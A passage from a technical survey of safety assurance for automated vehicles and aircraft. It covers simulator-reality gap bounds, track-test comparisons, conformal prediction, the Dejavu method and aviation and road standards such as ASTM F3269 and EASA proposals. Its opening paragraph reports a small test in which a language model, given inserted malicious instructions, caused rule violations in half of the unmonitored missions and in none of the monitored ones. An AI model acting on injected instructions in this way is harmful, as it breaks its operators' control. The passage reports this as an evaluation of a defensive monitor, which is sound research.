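The tests with an actual language model were much smaller, using a 3-billion-parameter model and 12 missions per condition. When the researchers inserted malicious instructions, the model caused a violation in 6 of 12 missions without the monitor and in none with it, although with so few missions the upper limit on the monitored violation rate is still 24 per cent. Without malicious instructions, the model caused only one violation in 12 unmonitored missions, yet the monitor blocked an average of 4.6 calls per mission. Checking a call took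 about 5 microseconds on average, excluding the language model's own running time.

The researchers wrote both the rules and the attacks, and they designed the seven families of scenarios that the random variations came from. The upper limit of 1.8 per cent therefore applies to new variations within those families, not to unforeseen kinds of attack.

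## Measuring the gap between a simulator and the real world

A failure rate from a simulator applies to the real machine only if the two behave alike. The difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does is the simulation gap, often called the reality gap. Engineers can measure parts of it quite precisely, but no method yet measures all of it well enough to support a claim about very rare accidents.

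The gap can mislead engineers in two ways. A simulator more benign than reality hides failures, a problem that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call false confidence in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). A harsher simulator produces failures that the real system never has, which engineers waste time investigating.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap in vehicle dynamics is the easiest to measure, because engineers can send the same commands to the real and simulated vehicles and compare how they move. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) makes this comparison between a small-scale car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car. The twin's turning radius was 14 per cent too small in right turns but 45 per cent too small in left turns, perhaps because its developers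 had calibrated it on right turns. Its braking distance was about 12 per cent too short, the same kind of error that made the forward-simulation monitor fail when the brakes were weak.

Engineers can also compare sensors directly, by placing an obstacle at a known distance and comparing the output of the real and simulated cameras or lidars. A few researchers use chambers with artificial rain and fog. But no test rig can reproduce every scene a camera may record, and an error in the image matters only if it changes what the vehicle does. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that better images may leave the behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict near a braking threshold.

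The behaviour of other people is harder to measure. Recordings show how drivers and pedestrians usually move, but they contain few emergencies and little evidence of how people would react to an automated car that does something unusual. In track tests, the pedestrian is often a programmed dummy. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 84 dealt only with perception and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users.

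A track test cannot show how often a situation occurs, because the engineers decide what happens on the track. To measure that, they have to observe the place where the system will operate, and their figures become outdated when the traffic or the season changes.

A hazard that nobody thought to simulate has no simulated version to compare it with. Data from real operation can only give an upper bound on how often such hazards occur in total. If 1,000 representative journeys include no hazard that is missing from the simulator, the zero-failure bound implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that such hazards occur in fewer than 0.3 per cent of journeys.

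### One number for the whole gap

A general inequality connects the real failure probability to the simulated one:

$$P_{real}(\text{failure}) \le P_{sim}(\text{failure}) + \mathrm{TV}(P_{sim}, P_{real}).$$

The last term is the total variation distance, which also appears in the bound for calibrated alarms. Every event that could happen during a run, such as "the car ahead brakes hard in the rain", has a probability in the simulator and a probability in reality. The distance is the largest difference between the two across all events. Failure is one of these events, so its probabilities in the simulator and in reality differ by at most this distance.

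The overturned lorry from the earlier example appears in one real journey in 1,000 but never in the simulator, so the distance is at least 0.001, however accurate the simulator is otherwise.

Suppose engineers want to claim a failure probability of at most one in a million per journey. Even if the simulated probability were zero, the inequality would support this claim only if the distance were below one in a million. The engineers would therefore have to rule out every event that occurs more than once in a million real journeys but never in the simulator. Ruling out a single named event takes about 3 million real journeys without it. But 3 million real journeys without a failure would support the claim without the simulator.

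The distance can also be far too pessimistic, because it ignores how much two outcomes differ. If the simulated brakes always deliver exactly 5 metres per second squared and the real ones exactly 4.99, no simulated stop matches a real one. The distance is then 1, its maximum, and the inequality gives no useful bound.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *SPiDR* (2025) estimates it by running several simulators with randomly varied settings and measuring how much their predictions disagree. The resulting bound assumes that the real machine lies within or close to the range of settings. If every simulator is set up for dry asphalt, they may all predict the same stopping distance, which would be wrong on ice.

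### The same scenarios in simulation and on a track

Engineers can avoid estimating a distance between distributions by running the same scenarios in both worlds and counting how often the verdicts agree. Let $a$ be the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality, and $b$ the share of simulated successes that fail in reality. Then

$$P_{real}(\text{failure}) = P_{sim}(\text{failure})\,a + \bigl(1 - P_{sim}(\text{failure})\bigr)\,b.$$

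This holds if the paired scenarios occur in the same proportions as in operation. False confidence corresponds to $b$.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison with a full-size car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a simulated copy of a California test track and ran the open-source driving software Apollo both in simulation and on the track. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates for a few seconds and walks on. The car came too close to the pedestrian in about 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated variations. The researchers then tested seven of the variations on the track with a pedestrian dummy, in a total of 23 runs.

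Two of the seven variations had been unsafe in simulation. On the track, 5 of their 8 runs were unsafe (62.5 per cent), and in one the car hit the dummy. The other five variations had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were also safe (93.3 per cent). With so few runs, the 95 per cent intervals would be wide even if the runs were independent: 24 to 91 per cent for $a$, the rate of unsafe track runs in the first group, and 0.2 to 32 per cent for $b$, the same rate in the second group.

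With $a$ at 62.5 per cent and $b$ at 1 in 15, the formula gives a real failure rate of about 8 per cent, four times the simulated rate. Most of these failures come from cases that succeeded in simulation, because there are so many of them. The estimate is probably too high, since 10 of the 15 runs, including the unsafe one, used variations that Fremont and colleagues had picked for being close to failing ones. In the unsafe run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

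The researchers also entered the timings from four track runs into the simulator. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. The researchers concluded that the simulator was useful for choosing track tests but not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

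The 2025 study with the small-scale car compared more arrangements. It tested a neural network that steered from camera images and a conventional path planner that detected obstacles with lidar. The researchers ran both controllers through easy and hard obstacle layouts in the room where they had trained the network, and then in an unfamiliar room. In some tests, the real car received simulated sensor data, and in others it received real sensor data with virtual objects added (mixed reality). The table shows how many runs failed.

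| Test | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
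| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Overall failure rates were similar in simulation and reality, with 5 failures in 29 simulated runs and 7 in 29 real ones, but the failures occurred in different tests. None of the simulated failures recurred in reality, and in the tests where every simulated run succeeded, 7 of 24 real runs (29 per cent) failed. A simulator can therefore come close to the real failure rate without predicting which tests will fail.

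To find out why the lidar controller failed in the real world, the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all 8 runs of the hard layout in both simulation and the real world, so the failures came from perception, not the car's dynamics. Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every test, but it needs a real car and runs in real time, so it cannot run millions of tests. The failure rates are rough estimates, partly because the researchers repeated each real test in the first room until they had at least four successes.

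Such comparisons of verdicts are still rare. In the 2026 review, 132 of the 235 studies compared simulation with reality directly, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported how often tests passed or drivers had to take over. The reviewers call for shared benchmarks that report all four combinations of simulated and real passes and failures.

Paired trials can also correct a simulated average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) evaluates a robot that picks up objects, using 60 paired trials and up to 700 additional simulations. The method adjusts the simulated score by the difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials. The resulting confidence interval is narrower than the one from the real trials alone.

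The improvement depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real results, and here the correlation between the two was 0.59. By the standard formula for this kind of correction, even unlimited simulation would reduce the variance only to $1 - 0.59^2$, or 65 per cent, of its original value. The 60 real trials would then give an estimate as precise as about 92 real trials without simulation, which is useful but far from enough to replace real trials.

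The same limit on rare events applies to $b$. A claim of one in a million requires $b$ to be about that small, and showing this takes about 3 million real runs of scenarios that were safe in simulation. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people and half a day to set up their test, which left time for about 25 runs that day. At that rate, 3 million runs would take more than 300 years.

### Simulation-gap functions

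Engineers can also measure the gap state by state and design the controller to tolerate it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator whose results vary randomly. Let $f_i(x,u)$ be the model's prediction for coordinate $i$ of the next state, given state $x$ and command $u$, and $\hat f_i(x,u)$ the simulator's. The simulation-gap function $\gamma_i$ has to satisfy

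$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat f_i(x,u)] - f_i(x,u)\,\bigr| \le \gamma_i(x,u),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the simulator's random variation.

The researchers choose sample states so densely that every possible state lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. From each sample state, they run the simulator for one step with every allowed command, repeat this 1,000 times and average the results. An optimiser then fits a function $g_i$ that lies above all the measured differences, but as little above them as possible. The final bound is

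$$\gamma_i(x,u) = g_i(x,u) + L_i\,\varepsilon + \delta_i.$$

The term $L_i\,\varepsilon$ covers the states between the samples. $L_i$ is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the compared quantities can change from one state to the next. If $L_i$ is 2 and the nearest sample is at most $\varepsilon = 0.01$ away, the term adds 0.02 to the bound. The researchers estimate $L_i$ from data, so an abrupt change between two samples, such as at the edge of an icy patch, could invalidate the bound without anyone noticing.

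The term $\delta_i$ allows for the error in averaging a limited number of runs. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average of $N$ runs differs from the true mean by more than $\delta$ is at most the variance divided by $\delta^2 N$. More runs therefore give either higher confidence or a tighter bound.

The first test system was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the simulator Gazebo. An earlier controller, designed as if the simulator had no randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and the stated confidence was 95.95 per cent. The second was a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet. It had to stay within a given range, and the stated confidence was 93.8 per cent.

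The guarantee is weaker than these percentages suggest. It covers only the average path, which can run safely between two obstacles while individual runs hit one or the other. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, which does not establish the stated confidence for all states and commands at once. Some of the printed figures are also hard to reconcile. The formula yields a confidence of about 57 per cent with the variance given for the TurtleBot, and the allowed position error per step is eleven times the distance the robot can drive in a step.

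The method compares two computer models. It shows that a controller designed with a simple model will work in a detailed simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality. They leave measurements on real machines to future work. These would be laborious, because someone would have to put the robot into each sample state and repeat every command many times.

### Conformal prediction and its condition

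Conformal prediction, the ranking method behind the calibrated perception alarms, can also bound the gap without a smoothness constant or a model of the errors. Suppose engineers record the largest distance between the simulated and actual paths in each of 99 real test runs, and the 95th smallest of these distances is 0.4 metres. The next run then has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within 0.4 metres of its simulated path, so a monitor can add 0.4 metres to its safety margin.

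This works if the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. If the engineers did all their test runs in summer and the next run is in winter, the runs are not exchangeable and the 95 per cent figure no longer holds.

Calibrating on simulated data also breaks the condition. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) studies networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Engineers have to calibrate on synthetic images because only those have reliable labels. The network makes larger errors on real images, so the calibrated error regions are too small. Engineers can't tell this from the output, because the regions still have a plausible size and shape.

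*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes a robust version that assumes the deployment distribution is within a known distance of the calibration distribution and widens the margin to allow for the difference. If the total variation distance in the example is at most 3 per cent, the engineers can use the 98th smallest error as the margin instead of the 95th. If it may exceed 4 per cent, 99 runs are too few to support any finite margin at 95 per cent. The engineers cannot determine that distance from the calibration runs.

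### Dejavu: testing a new controller on the old one's records

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that avoids measuring the gap. It starts with a controller that already operates safely in the real world. Engineers train a possible replacement in simulation and use recorded real runs of the old controller to decide whether the replacement is safe enough to deploy.

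The method reweights the records by importance sampling, here to correct for a change of controller rather than traffic. Suppose the old controller changes lanes in 10 per cent of runs and the new one would do so in 20 per cent. Recorded runs with a lane change then count double, and the others count slightly less. If one lane change in ten leads to a safety violation and nothing else does, the old controller's violation rate is 1 per cent, and the reweighted records correctly predict 2 per cent for the new one. In a run with many steps, the weight is the product, over all the steps so far, of the ratio between the new controller's probability of taking the recorded action and the old one's.

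Dejavu then tests the claim that the new controller is unsafe by placing imaginary bets against it, much as the monitor for safety certificates does with a certificate. Engineers can check the result after every batch of records and deploy the controller as soon as the imaginary money reaches a set level. For an unlimited series of updates, Dejavu uses a total error budget to limit the probability of ever deploying an unsafe update. It divides this budget among the updates in shares of one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on, which add up to one.

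This argument does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. A poor simulator produces poor candidates, but the test rejects them and the old controller stays in place. A bound based on the gap would be much more sensitive to simulator error. Under Tangri and Calliess's formula, a total variation distance of 0.001 per step could raise the expected safety cost by 9.9, which is more than the total cost permitted in any of their benchmarks.

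Dejavu needs a safe starting controller and many independent real runs under unchanging conditions. The starting controller must choose its actions partly at random, with some chance of taking any action the new controller might take. A conventional controller that always gives the same command in the same state does not provide such data. In practice, the new controller must also stay close to the starting one, because otherwise the products of ratios become extremely large.

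Tangri and Calliess tested the method on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones, and a small grid world with icy tiles. In all three, the "real" environment was a second simulation with different settings. For example, the running robot's motors were 10 to 30 per cent stronger than in training. They repeated each test 20 times, with an error budget of 7.5 per cent for the updates and 2.5 per cent for the starting controller.

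Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within this budget on all three benchmarks and improved performance more than the other safe methods did. An older method that also tests candidates on recorded data was safe but hardly improved the controller. Training directly in the "real" environment gave the best performance but often produced unsafe controllers. *SPiDR* was safe and used no real data for training, but the researchers had to tune its caution separately for each "real" environment.

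Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million real steps for the running robot. At ten steps a second, that would be 11 days of continuous operation.

The experimental results are encouraging, but the theorem does not strictly cover them. It assumes that the weights never reach Dejavu's cap, and in the experiments some did. Capping makes a candidate look safer than it is. On average, it removed 20 per cent of the total weight for the running robot, 8 per cent for the goal task and 2 per cent for the grid world.

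The safety measure also suits frequent minor violations better than rare disasters. It is an expected cost in which each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, so a collision after 500 steps counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. Even if engineers counted failed runs instead, a limit of one failure in a million runs would require about 6 million recorded runs on average, according to Tangri and Calliess's formula for how much data is needed.

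### What engineers can measure and what they still assume

With a few hundred real runs, these methods can support claims at the level of about 1 per cent. Engineers can measure how much the simulated brakes differ from the real ones, measure how often a run that succeeds in simulation fails on the track, or check whether a slightly changed controller is still safe enough. Previously, they could only judge these from experience or from how realistic the simulator looked.

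All these figures depend on the assumption that future operation will resemble the conditions in which the engineers collected the data. The engineers can check this assumption during operation but cannot establish it beforehand. They also rely largely on judgement to estimate how often rare situations occur and which hazards are missing from their list. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real test results agree, and describes it as only a first step.

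The gap between simulation and reality is easier to measure for a monitor's onboard simulation than for a simulated test campaign. The result of a simulated four-second emergency stop depends mainly on the brakes, the road surface and the measured speed, and engineers can check it by repeating the stop hundreds of times on a track in different conditions. A simulated failure rate for a whole city also depends on what other people do and how often, which no track test can measure.

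## What aviation standards and regulators accept

Aviation authorities approve aircraft and operations, not runtime assurance as a method. The main industry standard for it, ASTM F3269, has existed since 2017, but no authority appears to have publicly accepted it as a way to show that an aircraft meets the rules. Companies therefore have to agree with the authority, for each project, on how much a monitor's proofs and tests count toward approval.

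### What an approval covers

A company seeking approval for an aircraft, called the applicant, must show that the design meets the airworthiness regulations. In the United States, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose rules for onboard systems prescribe results rather than methods. According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a system must perform its intended function and not introduce an unacceptable hazard.

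A monitor is part of the aircraft's design, so the approval covers the aircraft with the monitor installed. A company that put the same monitor in an aircraft that turns more slowly would need new evidence, because the backup manoeuvre might no longer stay within the safety limits.

A part's design assurance level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it, and how much evidence it needs. A safety assessment sets the level according to the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level isn't a measured failure rate, since no test could last long enough to demonstrate a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

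An authority can also accept an industry standard as a means of compliance, so that applicants can satisfy particular regulations by following it. For example, the FAA has accepted F3264-25 for 65 sections of Part 23, its rules for smaller aeroplanes. Manufacturers may propose other methods instead, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*. The subjects AVweb lists include stalls, structures and batteries, but not runtime assurance.

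Aviation authorities may approve a drone operation instead of certifying the aircraft in the traditional way. In Europe's "specific" category, the requirements depend on the risk of the mission. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a feasibility study by the German Aerospace Center for a cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land. A monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. Because a crash on unpopulated land would endanger few people, the operator needs less evidence than the maker of an airliner, but that evidence would not support flights over a city.

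### The architecture in ASTM F3269

The current edition of ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the primary controller the complex function and the backup controller the recovery function. A complex function is anything that has not gone through accepted aviation development practices. It may be a neural network or an ordinary car component whose source code the aircraft maker cannot obtain.

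Besides the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, the architecture contains an input manager, which checks data before the other parts use them. In ASTM's terms, data are "assured" if there is enough evidence that they are reliable. The safety components may not use unassured data directly, but the input manager can compare such data with other measurements and known models of behaviour, and pass them on as assured if they are consistent.

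If a drone is flying at 20 metres per second and its satellite receiver reports that it has moved 100 metres in one second, the input manager can reject the position because the drone cannot have moved that far. A neural network's report that no other aircraft is ahead is much harder to check, because an empty sky does not contradict any law of motion. The architecture therefore shows where engineers must deal with unreliable perception but does not specify a method for doing so.

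The monitor continuously evaluates the aircraft, the complex function or both. If it consists of several smaller monitors, they may recommend different escape maneuvers, such as a climb to avoid the ground and a descent to avoid another aircraft. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, designers must specify which recommendation has priority, so that the switch always receives a single instruction. The standard does not prescribe the priorities.

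ASTM counts any violation of the predefined safety bounds as a failure of the runtime assurance system. The monitor must therefore act at a stricter threshold, which leaves enough room for every delay and for the manoeuvre itself. The 2017 edition divides the time needed into four parts:

$$t_{recovery} = t_{input} + t_{decision} + t_{start} + t_{manoeuvre}.$$

The threshold for switching to the recovery function must allow for the time it takes to process the sensor data, decide and switch, begin the recovery manoeuvre, and bring the manoeuvre to full effect. If the first three steps take half a second in total, a drone flying at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area covers 10 metres before it starts to turn. If it moves another 30 metres towards the edge during the turn, the threshold must be at least 40 metres inside the boundary, plus any safety margin.

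The recovery function must keep the aircraft in a safe state or return it to one. It may fly less efficiently than the complex function. But under Nagarajan and colleagues' rule of equal assurance, it needs level A if a failure of the complex function would be catastrophic. The 2021 edition states the rule more generally and leaves the level to the safety assessment.

### What changed from 2017 and what the applicant must supply

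The 2017 edition was written for drones, and the monitor it described watched only the aircraft's state. In the 2021 edition, the monitor may also watch the complex function directly. The standard now uses the term "larger system", which can mean a whole aircraft or one of its parts, such as the engine. ASTM says the standard may also suit some aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

A person can now serve as the complex function or the recovery function. In an example from an FAA software specialist, an autopilot keeps learning during flight. A conventional recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot is a second backup.

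The new edition also has the explicit aim of letting companies upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Simplex served the same purpose in factories.

The 2017 edition warns that false alarms undermine users' confidence. It also treats repeated takeovers during one flight as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly, so an operator may have reason to ground an aircraft even when the monitor has kept it within its limits.

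To comply, the applicant derives requirements for its own system from the standard, writes them into the specification of the larger system, and then verifies and validates them. ASTM allows any "acceptable engineering practices" for verification and validation. The evidence could include tests or a proof like the one that NASA's theorem prover checked.

The applicant must also choose the safety bounds, thresholds and margins, and carry out the safety assessment. The standard does not cover hardware-software integration, although a correct monitor can still fail if it shares an overloaded processor. Two applicants could follow the same three steps and build monitors of very different quality.

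In 2017, ASTM expected its F3269 standard to become an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. In 2021, ASTM noted that there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. FAA staff helped write the new edition, but that does not mean the FAA has accepted it. An applicant may have agreed with an authority to use F3269 in a particular project without either announcing it.

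### A neural controller under US military criteria

The US armed forces judge the airworthiness of their aircraft by a separate set of criteria, the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking et al., 2023) examines whether a neural network with a safety filter could satisfy them. It makes a general argument for this type of design, not for a particular aircraft.

The handbook assumes that engineers can verify the controller itself. Rowanhill and colleagues write this reasoning as

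$$C_v \wedge V_v \;\therefore\; V_p.$$

If the engineers have verified the required properties of the controller ($C_v$) and of the vehicle ($V_v$), they may conclude that the aircraft has the safety properties $V_p$. With a filter, the reasoning becomes

$$C'_v \wedge R_v \wedge V'_v \;\therefore\; V_p.$$

Here $R_v$ stands for the properties of the filter, and $C'_v$ and $V'_v$ stand for simpler properties of the controller and vehicle. The engineers no longer have to show that every command from the network is safe, but they have to explain why the three new parts are enough, because the handbook does not explain this.

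Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed the handbook's sections on system safety (14) and computer systems (15) and found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate the software to ensure that it does not contribute to hazardous events. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all functions of the integrated system.

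Their argument for both criteria starts from the fact that every command passes through the filter, which keeps an aircraft inside the safe set if it starts there. They then have to show that the barrier functions correctly represent the safety limits, that the filter can satisfy all of them at once, and that it finds a command in time.

According to the paper, the applicant would have to supply 51 pieces of evidence, though the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 55. The evidence includes mathematical derivations, expert reviews, limits on wind and other disturbances, and simulations of unusual cases. Most items are analyses, reviews or simulations, and the breakdown lists only one item of performance analysis and testing. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well the models match the real aircraft.

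Rowanhill and colleagues claim only partial success on criterion 14.3.3, because the filter prevents only the hazards that its constraints describe. They list no such limitation for criterion 15.2.3. Their definition of a safe command assumes that the aircraft carries out the command correctly, so a jammed control surface needs a separate argument. They did not have time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6 on systems and control behaviour.

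The US Air Force Research Laboratory supported the work, but the paper does not represent the Air Force's official position. Certifying officials would still have to decide whether the argument is convincing and whether a real project's evidence supports it.

### The FAA's principles and research reports

The FAA's 2024 roadmap acknowledges that the industry has no established method for assuring the safety of AI. Its principles for developing one are that applicants should use existing aviation rules where these are adequate, start with applications where a failure would do little harm, and extend the methods as they gain experience.

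The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation, and calls for different assurance methods for each. This matters for runtime assurance because test results for a fixed network still apply to it later. If the network keeps changing, only the evidence about the monitor and backup may remain valid, and only if that evidence does not rely on the network's past behaviour.

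The system's designer remains responsible for it. The FAA rejects descriptions of AI as a copilot because they make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. A company therefore cannot shift responsibility to the network, or to the pilot by default, when a monitor fails to intervene.

The FAA said it would update the roadmap periodically. A July 2026 report for the FAA still cites the first version, and nothing appears to have replaced it.

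*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assesses runtime assurance as a way to reduce risk, together with contingency management, which is planning how an aircraft should respond when something goes wrong. The report concludes that safety-critical use of AI needs significant advances in both assurance methods and certification processes. It recommends new standards specifically for AI and more research on monitoring during operation.

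This is the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so its date can make the work seem more recent than it is. The report's recommendations do not create a new route to approval, and there is no sign that the FAA has adopted them as policy.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) uses the Overarching Properties as a different way to argue that a network is safe. These are three general properties that could replace a long list of prescribed development steps. The FAA and NASA are considering them as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit.

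- Intent: the requirements correctly and completely express what the system should do.
- Correctness: the finished system meets those requirements under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The example is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three separate perception units. Each unit has a filter that rejects unsuitable images and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assign level A because losing the steering or steering in the wrong direction could be catastrophic.

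Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and require a countermeasure for each, either in the perception unit or in a later component.

For example, the network may fail when an image is slightly tilted or noisy, so one requirement is that the training data include all known variations of this kind. But even a well-trained network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has never processed before, and the perception unit cannot recognise the mistake. For this case, another requirement is that the flight management system must announce that it cannot determine the aircraft's position if all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

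This countermeasure is a simple monitor, and like any comparison between similar components, it can miss errors that those components share. If the same shadow or runway marking misleads two of the networks in the same way, they will agree on a wrong position, and the requirement as written will not trigger an alarm. The alarm also only announces a problem, so without a human supervisor the design would still need a backup that uses other sensors and can bring the aircraft to a stop. Paul and colleagues call the use of three units a simple illustration and do not assess the quality of their example requirements.

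The network is also far from a level A product. Other researchers had trained it on about 179,000 flight simulator images, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Its average squared error was about four to six times as high on night images as on daytime images. This does not weaken the argument's structure, which is what the report examines, but the network behind the argument has not been shown to meet level A.

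Paul and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether a dataset represents real operating conditions, and how to detect a network's failures during operation. They also concede that it is hard to prove a list of failure conditions is complete. The report states that it "does not constitute FAA policy".

### EASA's proposed requirements

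The European authority, EASA, has written more detailed guidance than the FAA, but much of it is still only proposed. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a draft set of specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026, EASA was still moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

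EASA sorts applications by the role that people play. Level 0 covers automated processing of information without a link to decisions, and level 1 covers assistance to a person. At level 2, the system can act automatically under human oversight. At level 3, it can act with little or no human intervention in real time. (These levels are separate from the design assurance levels A to E.)

In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says it expects applicants to show that the system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. This includes requirements, robustness tests, controls on training data quality, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Users also need to understand the system's limits, and the people who oversee it need workable alerts and ways to override it. EASA adds that putting a person "in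 the loop" is not enough by itself.

The paper also raises the question of how the operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This operational monitoring can run for weeks or months and lead to a new software version. A runtime monitor has to stop a dangerous command within a fraction of a second, so an applicant may need both. Records of a runtime monitor's interventions could help reveal a gradual decline, but they will not include dangers the monitor missed.

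EASA's rule for software tools follows a logic similar to that of runtime assurance. An AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody independently checks everything it produces, but it does need it if people rely on its output without such a check. However, the rule covers tools that aviation organisations use in their work, and does not establish that a monitor exempts an onboard network from assurance.

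EASA's more detailed guidance is in its Concept Paper on AI. The second issue, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. The proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August 2026, adds level 3 and reinforcement learning. Both additions matter for learned controllers, since designers often train them by reinforcement learning and want them to act without waiting for a person.

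### The unfinished standard for machine learning

The industry's own standard for developing learned components is behind schedule. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards organisation, has worked on it since 2019 and will publish it under two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to its presentation that month (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026.

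According to the 2025 draft, the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. Applicants may not use it if the safety assessment requires a level above C, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A second issue is to cover reinforcement learning.

F3269 describes how to contain a component that engineers cannot assure, while the draft ARP6983 / ED-324 covers how to assure the learned component itself. The draft groups one or more networks and the associated data processing into a "machine learning constituent" and sets objectives for developing it. Existing standards cover the rest of the aircraft.

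The two approaches could work together if a safety assessment gave enough credit to a level A monitor and backup. The assessment might then assign the supervised network level C or lower, and the new standard could apply to it. The draft would still exclude a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A monitor that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles might have an acceptable training method, but its required level could be too high for the standard.

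The table gives the status of each document and what an applicant who followed it would have shown.

| Document | Status | Shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published; no known acceptance by an authority | The monitor, switch and backup meet the requirements that the applicant derived | The requirements cover every hazard |
| Argument by Rowanhill and colleagues | Research proposal | The filter enforces the listed limits, if the models are right | Compliance with the whole handbook |
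| FAA roadmap | Principles and plans | Nothing yet, as it contains no procedure to comply with | Safety of any particular system |
| June 2026 report | Research recommendations | Nothing yet, for the same reason | Safety of any particular system |
| Argument by Paul and colleagues | Research; not FAA policy | The requirements are right and met, and every listed failure has a countermeasure | The list is complete |
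| EASA specifications | Proposal | The system works safely within its declared domain, with suitable human oversight | Safety outside that domain |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | The developers built a fixed, supervised network with the rigour required up to level C | Suitability for functions above level C |

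## What road-vehicle rules ask of simulation and safety monitors

European and UN rules accept simulation as evidence of an automated vehicle's safety if the manufacturer shows that the simulator agrees with physical tests. They set no figure for how close the agreement must be. US federal rules require no such evidence before a vehicle goes on sale.

### Who decides that a vehicle is safe enough

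In aviation, an authority examines the design before the aircraft may enter service, whereas American car makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets these standards for equipment such as brakes and lamps, and can order a recall if a defect appears later. No federal standard covers how an automated driving system behaves in traffic, although some states, such as California, require permits.

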